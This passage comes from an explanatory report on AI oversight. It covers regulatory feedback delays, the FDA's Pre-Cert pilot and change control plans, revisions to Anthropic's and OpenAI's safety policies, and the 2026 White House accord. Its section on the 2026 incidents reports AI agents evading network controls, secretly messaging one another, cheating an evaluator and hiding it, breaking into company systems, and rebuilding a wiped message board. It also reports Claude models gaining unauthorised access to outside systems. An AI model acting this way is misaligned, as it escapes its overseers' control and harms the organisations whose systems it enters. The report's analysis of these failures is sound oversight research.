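| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 129 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 | −3 |

Correcting 80% of the error at each step works almost at once when the regulator has current information. With a delay of two periods, the same policy makes the error grow. By step 3 the error has fallen to 20, but the regulator is still using the step 1 figure of 100, so it subtracts another 80. Correcting 20% at each step takes longer but brings the error close to zero.

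For AI, a period is the time between updates to the rules. If a standards body updates its requirements every quarter using six-month-old data on harm, the delay is two periods, and each update should correct well under 62% of the measured error. If the body switched to monthly updates with data of the same age, the delay would be six periods and the limit would fall to 24%. A body that updates its rules more often therefore needs to make smaller corrections each time, unless it also speeds up measurement.

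Gentle correction has its own cost when the technology keeps moving. Suppose that new capabilities add *g* to the error in every period. If the process is stable, the error no longer settles at zero but at

*x* = *g* ÷ *k*.

With *g* = 10, a correction rate of 0.8 leaves a lasting error of 12.5, while a rate of 0.2 leaves one of 50. A regulator with slow measurements must therefore choose between overshooting and staying well behind. It could set a stricter target to allow for the lag, but faster measurement would address the cause.

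A rule can also take account of corrections already under way. At the end of 2009 the Swedish pension system had a deficit of SEK 323 billion, which would have been SEK 410 billion without the balancing rule. The next cut was therefore based on the smaller deficit. The regulator in the table keeps cutting because it doesn't take account of its earlier cuts.

The equation also gives equal weight to errors in both directions. If a mistake could cause irreversible disaster, it may be better to tighten the rules sharply and relax them slowly, even if they are sometimes stricter than necessary.

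### Cases the rule did not foresee

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described another limit on preset rules in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs as many distinct responses as the disturbances it must counter.

The law assumes that no single response produces the same result for two different disturbances. Under that assumption, a regulator that faces *D* disturbances and has *R* responses can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D* ÷ *R*. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain possible. Keeping the outcome constant would take 12 responses.

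Sometimes one response deals with several problems. Switching off an AI model could stop it from helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, even if nobody knew exactly how it was being misused. But it wouldn't affect copies that had already been stolen.

A market-wide halt responds the same way to every kind of fall in the index. A 15-minute pause may help if traders are panicking or a computer has gone wrong, but it won't change the economic effects of a pandemic. It can also miss serious problems in individual shares. In the crash of May 2010, some shares fell to a single cent, but the index didn't fall far enough to trigger a halt. Exchanges later added limits for individual shares, which the original rule could not have produced by itself.

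Even when the American rule worked as planned, people supplied some of the responses it lacked. On each of the four days in March 2020, staff from the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before the index had fallen 7%, and they stayed on the line until all shares were trading again. The main futures exchange had no automatic link to the trigger, so its staff halted trading by hand about a minute after the trigger was hit.

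An automatic rule for AI would similarly need people with the authority to restrict a model when it causes a problem that no test covered. Those people might also be able to relax the rule under pressure. A company or industry body could limit that risk by letting staff tighten restrictions immediately but requiring an outside regulator's approval to loosen them.

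## Medical software: the FDA's attempts at oversight that keeps up with updates

Medical software is difficult to regulate because it changes after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat disease, under a legal framework that dates from 1976. The agency reviews one version of a product, and the manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

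Software companies update their products often, and some updates fix dangerous faults, so a slow review can do harm. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that machine-learning software, which learns its task from data, can diverge from the version the FDA reviewed if it keeps learning while in use. Even a model that doesn't change can become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients.

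### Vetting the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot, known as Pre-Cert. An FDA official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the aim was to replace "episodic" oversight with something more continuous. More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple. It stopped at nine because federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more parties.

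FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the program's planned stages. The FDA would first appraise a company's "organizational excellence", which included how it tested software, managed risks and handled complaints. For each product from an approved company, the agency would decide whether a review was needed before sale. If so, the review would be shorter than usual. After the product went on sale, the company would monitor how well it worked, and the results could affect later reviews.

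The FDA tested Pre-Cert in two ways. First, its staff took old applications and replaced some of the software paperwork with a summary of an appraisal of the company. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that the company had passed, or with a full report, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered. Second, the agency took new applications from volunteers and prepared a mock Pre-Cert file for each, to see whether the file would support the same decision as a normal review. Every product still went through the normal review, so the pilot produced no evidence on whether Pre-Cert would have kept patients as safe as the normal review did.

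### Why the pilot ended

The FDA closed the pilot in September 2022. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes most of the pilot's difficulties to the law. The agency could formally try the approach only on applications for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and the nine companies produced few of those. Any special conditions it set for a pilot product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. It could not require participants to provide extra data, and although they volunteered a good deal, it came in forms that were hard to compare. The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was not practical without new legislation. During the pilot, at least one industry group had argued that the agency needed Congress's approval, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*.

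The FDA had also started its appraisals of companies without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It collected 250 possible indicators and metrics, on matters such as defects, complaints and withdrawn updates, but never settled on a standard set. It found that a good appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Even if Congress had given the FDA more power, the agency would still have had to work out what it could infer about a particular product from a company's general competence.

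Pre-Cert was based on the idea that companies with consistently good processes make safe software. Responsible Care's certification, which had no detectable effect, was based on a similar idea. The FDA did at least learn that data on how well a company's processes worked were more informative than its written procedures.

Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that Pre-Cert deserves another try with more support from Congress. He has a point, because the pilot was too small to show that Pre-Cert would fail. A second attempt would need to compare faults and injuries from precertified companies' products with those from similar products that went through normal review.

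### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA had already proposed a narrower idea, the predetermined change control plan, in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report. A manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make in the plan and submits it with its application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan together, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

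A plan has three parts, as the FDA explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. It also states whether a person or the software itself will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users about the update. It includes the pass marks.
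- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves worrying images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the accuracy figures blank, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that the original model finds 88% of misplaced tubes. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on images from new hospitals, provided that tests show with 95% confidence limits that the new version finds at least 85%. The test set contains 400 images of misplaced tubes that played no part in the training. The limits are roughly

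*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ 400),

where *s* is the share of misplaced tubes that the model finds in the test.

If the retrained model finds 360 of the 400, *s* is 90% and the limits are 87.1% and 92.9%. The lower limit is above 85%, so the model passes. If it finds 344, *s* is 86% and the lower limit is 82.6%. The model fails despite scoring above 85%, because its true rate could plausibly be below that floor. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, since a model could find every misplaced tube by flagging every image.

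| What happens | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|
| The retrained model passes | Release it, update the instructions and keep a record |
| It fails | Record the failure and leave the old version in use |
| It fails for a reason unrelated to the plan | Fix the problem and repeat the test |
| The manufacturer has to change how it decides which answers are correct | In most cases, apply to the FDA again |
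| The model also learns to spot a collapsed lung | Apply to the FDA before adding the feature, however accurate it is |

A manufacturer that released the failed version would generally be breaking the law, and the FDA could seek to seize the product or get a court order against the company.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original. If each version only had to come within three percentage points of the one before, five updates could take the model from 88% to 73% without failing a test.

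### Evidence of use and evidence of safety

In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 devices that used AI or machine learning, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures show that manufacturers want the plans and can get them approved, but they don't show how many have updated a product under one.

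At least one company has updated its software after the FDA authorised it along with a plan for changes. IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. After the FDA authorised Fibresolve and its plan in 2024, IMVARIA developed a second version that also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version.

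*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. To pass, the new version had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and clear more than 80% of those without it. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old version on either measure, after allowing for chance.

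The new version passed the test. It detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old version, and gave 26 false alarms instead of 29. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The test was better at ruling out a serious decline than at proving an improvement, and an update that was a few points worse could also have passed.

Reusing the same patients made the comparison fairer, but developers can tune software to familiar cases, and the FDA wants manufacturers to explain how they will prevent this. Using new cases each time would avoid that problem but leave another. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test by luck, a manufacturer that tries ten such models has a 40% chance that at least one will pass:

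1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A plan can limit the number of attempts or demand a higher score after each failure.

The Fibresolve scans also date from 2005 to 2018, and some of the study's authors work for IMVARIA. Neither this study nor the count of devices includes data on patients after an update, so neither shows whether the plans are safe in practice. Testing that would require comparing diagnostic errors, injuries and recalls for devices with and without plans. Recall counts alone could mislead, as near-miss counts can, because closer monitoring finds more faults.

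Outsiders would struggle to make the comparison from public documents. Of the public summaries for devices authorised in 2024, only 43.5% reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity, which makes it hard to judge whether a device will work as well at another hospital. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance covers monitoring plans for detecting changes in the data a device receives, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The current edition of its guidance on change control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), also discusses monitoring and returning to an earlier version after a bad update, but guidance of this kind is not binding.

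### Why the narrower approach survived

Change control plans had a clear legal basis, which Pre-Cert lacked. They also required the FDA to decide whether a particular change would be safe if it passed a particular test, which is easier than deciding whether a company is trustworthy in general. When a change fails its test, the hospital keeps a version that the FDA has authorised or that has already passed.

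The manufacturer still runs the tests, as Boeing did under delegated certification, but it can make only the changes the FDA approved beforehand. It also has to choose its test method before seeing the results, so it has less freedom than German banks had in estimating default risk. It still has an incentive to cheat, because it gains from a pass and holds the records. The FDA or an independent laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests, as in the Gujarat trial.

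The limits that make these plans safer also make them less flexible. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes, so a manufacturer that later thinks of a better one will usually have to apply again. The FDA is willing to consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the automatic updates in advance. Updates within those boundaries can then take effect quickly.

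### Limits for software that can do almost anything

This method suits products whose failures are easy to list. The feeding-tube software can miss a misplaced tube or raise a false alarm, and a hospital can count both. A chatbot that answers patients' questions can fail in far more ways. It might invent a drug interaction, miss a sign of a stroke in a long conversation or reassure someone who needs an ambulance.

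In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency thinks it is impractical to test every input such a device might receive, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is considering assessing these devices more like hospitals assess doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication, and would then have to work in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

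That trade is reasonable only if monitoring finds mistakes quickly and someone can withdraw the device. A wrong answer to a patient at home may leave no record that a hospital would see. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper also does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do any of this. Uncertainty about that power hampered Pre-Cert from the start. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that American and British regulators were still working on their frameworks in October.

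Many of these devices are also built on another company's general-purpose model, so a device can change when that company updates the model, even if the device's manufacturer has done nothing. A partial remedy is to let the manufacturer keep using a fixed version of the model until the new one passes the tests in the manufacturer's plan. The FDA has proposed a separate file on the underlying model, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe.

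Change control plans could therefore work for some narrow uses of a general-purpose model, such as summarising one type of scan report, but they are harder to apply to the model itself. A regulator could still approve some routine changes in advance, such as a stricter filter or a fix for a known way around the safeguards, and require a full review for any change that made the model more capable. Under Hassabis's proposal, for example, companies would then not need a 30-day review for every small update.

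But developers can't always tell beforehand which changes will make a model more capable. The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical patient monitor that a manufacturer retrains to detect emergencies more reliably. Unexpectedly, the new version can also predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer must apply to the FDA before advertising this ability, and until then few doctors are likely to rely on it. People can use a general-purpose model's new ability as soon as they discover it, even if the company doesn't know it exists. A plan for such a model would have to include tests for dangerous abilities that the developer never meant to add.

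## AI companies' safety policies and voluntary pledges

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have written safety frameworks for their own models. These are similar to the change control plans that medical device makers write, but the FDA has to approve a device maker's plan before it can be used, while an AI company approves its own framework, runs the tests and can change the rules later.

### Promises that tighten as models improve

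Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of ability. ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources to make chemical or biological weapons.

If a new model did well enough on biology tests to need ASL-3, Anthropic would have to add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and keep looking for ways around them. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if Anthropic can't put these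 protections in place in time.

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The second version has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends what those safeguards should be.

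Companies say these policies have changed what they do. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build more accurate filters against weapons-related questions. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and when it has been unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it has applied the stricter rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Concern about lawsuits or its reputation might have led Anthropic to build the filters anyway, so the policy's own contribution is uncertain. The best evidence in the policy's favour is its influence on other companies and on the law.

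### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The table sorts the main changes listed in the July 2026 edition's log.

| Date | Stricter or more open | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Allows up to six months between full rounds of testing, instead of three |
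| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | Requires regular public reports on risk | Drops the promise to pause |
| April 2026 (two revisions) | Lets an internal trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
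| May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, in a direction the log does not make clear | |
| July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public report | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research and lets fewer staff see complete reports |

AI companies have revised their safety policies quickly by the standards of older industries. The FDA's change control plans, for example, took about three years to go from proposal to law. Companies had good reasons for loosening some of their rules. Anthropic, for instance, found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

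The weakness is that Anthropic can also relax a rule just as it starts to matter. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into practice. It explained that misuse by many people was more likely to come from a trick that defeated the filters than from an employee stealing the model's weights. That may be right, but Anthropic could make the change without outside approval.

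The July 2026 change is harder to assess. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The change addresses cases where AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without the tools, and the tools doubled it. The overall pace would be unchanged, so under the new wording the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect a sudden acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect.

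But the same threshold helps determine when outside review is required and when the company's remaining promises to delay take effect. Whatever its motive, Anthropic also postponed its own strictest duties by narrowing the definition. A bank benefits in a similar way when it chooses a risk model that understates its risk.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In explaining the change, Anthropic first said that its tests had been less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

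Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once the dangers became clear, but they moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were more than any single company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to meet. A company that promised to pause until it met such a standard could end up pausing indefinitely. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes.

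The central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is about rivals. If one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Some invented figures show what this argument requires. Suppose that in a given year a careful company's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models have a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the total is

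1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595,

or about 6%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 5%. Stopping makes the world more dangerous only if it pushes the rivals' risk above 5.95%, perhaps because they no longer feel pressure to match the careful company's safeguards.

That could happen, but nobody can measure it. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all make it, none of them stops.

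Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race with a rival that has weak safety measures, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

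The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw Anthropic's change as a broken commitment, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that people could easily have got a different impression. Replying to the post, a critic on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

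Both accounts can be true, since a document can allow revisions while the people who promote it call it a firm commitment. Anthropic notes that it could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. Dropping the promise openly is better than that. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. However, the company withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to keep it.

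### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify those risks. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress toward them.

Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model above the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. In February, its models did not yet require one. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, has also been able to require a public or private review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The trust must approve the reviewers, which is stricter than letting managers choose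 them, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

Even a damning review would not block a model, because Anthropic's chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Another outside firm checks about once a year that Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but does not assess whether they reduced any risk. Responsible Care's certifiers similarly examined management systems, with no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

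### The incidents and pauses of 2026

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's controls failed repeatedly between May and July 2026. The company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, got around network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity tests. They exchanged messages that the tests were supposed to prevent, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

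Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing a separate model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

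On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. The company limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

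On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter, and within days OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

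These decisions are evidence for self-regulation. The pauses delayed OpenAI in a race with its competitors. The Critical threshold worked roughly as its designers intended, leading to a public warning and restrictions on the model. The halted rollout in September is the most persuasive case because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public could use the model.

The evidence against these policies is stronger. OpenAI paused training in August and September only after agents had got past its controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model other than Astra. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical, so the model involved in the break-in had not triggered the rule requiring safeguards during development. Either the threshold was too high or OpenAI had misjudged the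 model. The break-in also happened during testing, so a rule that only restricted release could not have prevented it.

OpenAI's framework allows a Critical model to go on sale once the safeguards are good enough, so the release of Astra did not break it. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, 27 days after first raising the possibility that the model was Critical. It had also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. The events of the summer had given it good reason to, just as the 2008 crisis gave Sweden's parliament good reason to change its pension formula. But Sweden's politicians had to pass a law in public and then face the voters.

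After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, which is how shared safety data works in aviation. But Anthropic had not found these cases before it searched for them.

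An outside auditor could easily have missed them. Suppose that the evidence for each of the first three cases was in a single record. An auditor who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Even a random fifth of the records, the share of readings that engineering colleges repeated in Gujarat, would have given a chance of only

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

That fifth would be more than 28,000 records. Companies can use monitor models to read all of them, but an auditor who relies on a company's monitor has to trust that company's software.

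### Why companies struggle to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down improvements to its models. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Altman agreed and made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company should see problems that occasional visitors would miss. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, however, that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

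They also describe the pressure on companies to keep going. A laboratory that slows its own work can't slow its rivals, and it might lose years of progress without making the world safer. Amodei thinks that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Large computing bills add to the pressure, because companies need new products to sell in order to pay them. The Information estimates that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

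An agreement among AI companies to slow down would solve part of this problem but expose them to legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies might win, but the suits give their lawyers a reason to advise against any joint pause the government has not approved.

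Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller first step that doesn't require rivals to agree. Each company would publish the name of the person who can stop a model, the date that arrangement began and the number of decisions that changed after someone objected. It would also state whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop a model. Testing matters because such controls can fail, as the kill switch did on 20 September. These disclosures would help outsiders tell whether a company's control works or exists only in writing.

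### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced safety commitments from seven AI companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More companies joined that September. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the July pledges as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Three years later, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act.

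At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of developers, including Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The promise has had some effect, since published frameworks are now common. But the commitment not to proceed is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets a company continue because its rivals might be worse.

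Compliance with voluntary pledges is difficult to measure because scorers usually have to rely on what companies disclose. They can give a company points for publishing test results or describing its security, but a company that protects its model weights well and keeps the details secret may score no better than one that hardly protects them. A high score may also reflect good public relations. To measure compliance properly, scorers would need access to companies' systems, and the pledges would need clear standards for passing.

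Rost assesses institutions rather than individual companies, and considers the voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six arrangements studied. These are one researcher's judgements, but Rost's test of accountability is useful. It requires that outsiders be able to observe what a company does, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Anthropic's risk reports help outsiders observe what it does, and its outside reviews could help them demand explanations. A company that ignored its reviewers would face bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if it had broken a law, but the policy gives outsiders no power to penalise it.

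### The White House accord

The federal government moved back towards voluntary oversight in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government checks on frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but smaller laboratories were unhappy that the resulting rulebook remained private.

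On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four of the six companies had been among the first seven to sign in 2023. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The areas include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unexpectedly.
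2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review explains. It doesn't name the auditors, define their qualifications or independence, or require anyone to publish their findings. It also doesn't specify what the board committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

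The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends the approach as flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Audits can find weaknesses in a company's procedures before anyone is harmed, and if something does go wrong, the records could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. Cato also argues that the accord may have more force than it appears, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke its public promises.

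The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers. If a company said that an independent auditor had checked its controls when no audit had taken place, the case would be fairly simple. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word used in the accord. Enforcement could also lead companies to avoid specific promises so that they can't be accused of breaking them.

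On 4 October, Trump made the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, one of four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. An official with both jobs might hesitate to take a leading American AI company to court.

Cato also worries that a new company that hasn't signed the accord might ignore the standard, and it objects that smaller developers had no say in it. The accord doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that fails to meet the standard, so officials could use it to justify arbitrary penalties. A law could set out both the companies' duties and the limits on the government's power.

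Other critics focused on the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, publish their methods and submit to independent checks of their work. Those changes would help, but her proposal would still let companies choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat.

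The AI researcher Gary Marcus summarised the accord as an agreement by the companies "not to be regulated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argues that existing laws on defective products and negligence already apply to AI companies. If she is right, a company that honours the accord can still lose in court under those laws. But lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, so they are a poor substitute for checks before a dangerous model is in use.

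NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to. An audit that a company would have commissioned anyway is weak evidence that the accord had an effect. Stronger evidence would be a company letting outside evaluators into its systems for the first time, or a board committee holding back a model that managers wanted to release.

At their meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies also promised to announce by the end of the year how they would monitor models for unexpected access to other systems, according to CNA. Their board committees aim to review compliance by the end of January. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards, and until those standards exist, the auditors may have only each company's own rules to apply.

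## AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Monitor models can read every record, while a human auditor would have to read a sample. Some engineers also want software that checks AI systems, enforces policy on them and revises its own rules as conditions change. That would be the most literal form of self-regulating, self-adjusting oversight. Commercial products already check AI systems and enforce some policies, but software that rewrites its own rules is still mostly a proposal.

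### What "autonomic governance" would do

Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argues in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM) that compliance should work somewhat like cloud-computing software, which can restart a failed service without human approval. His team ran a platform that sent two million notices a second across 47 markets, but each new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance reviews. The "autonomic governance" he proposes would enforce policies as they changed, adjust to the level of risk and correct violations before they spread.

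A reader objected that Chandel's proposal was like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel then narrowed it so that people would write the rules, and software would apply them to routine work such as fraud detection and stop for a human decision when the stakes were high. He says such systems have handled billions in value more reliably than manual review, but he gives no error rates that would let readers check the comparison.

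Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want content filters and access limits that change with a model's behaviour, but the only source they cite for policies that adapt by themselves is a report.

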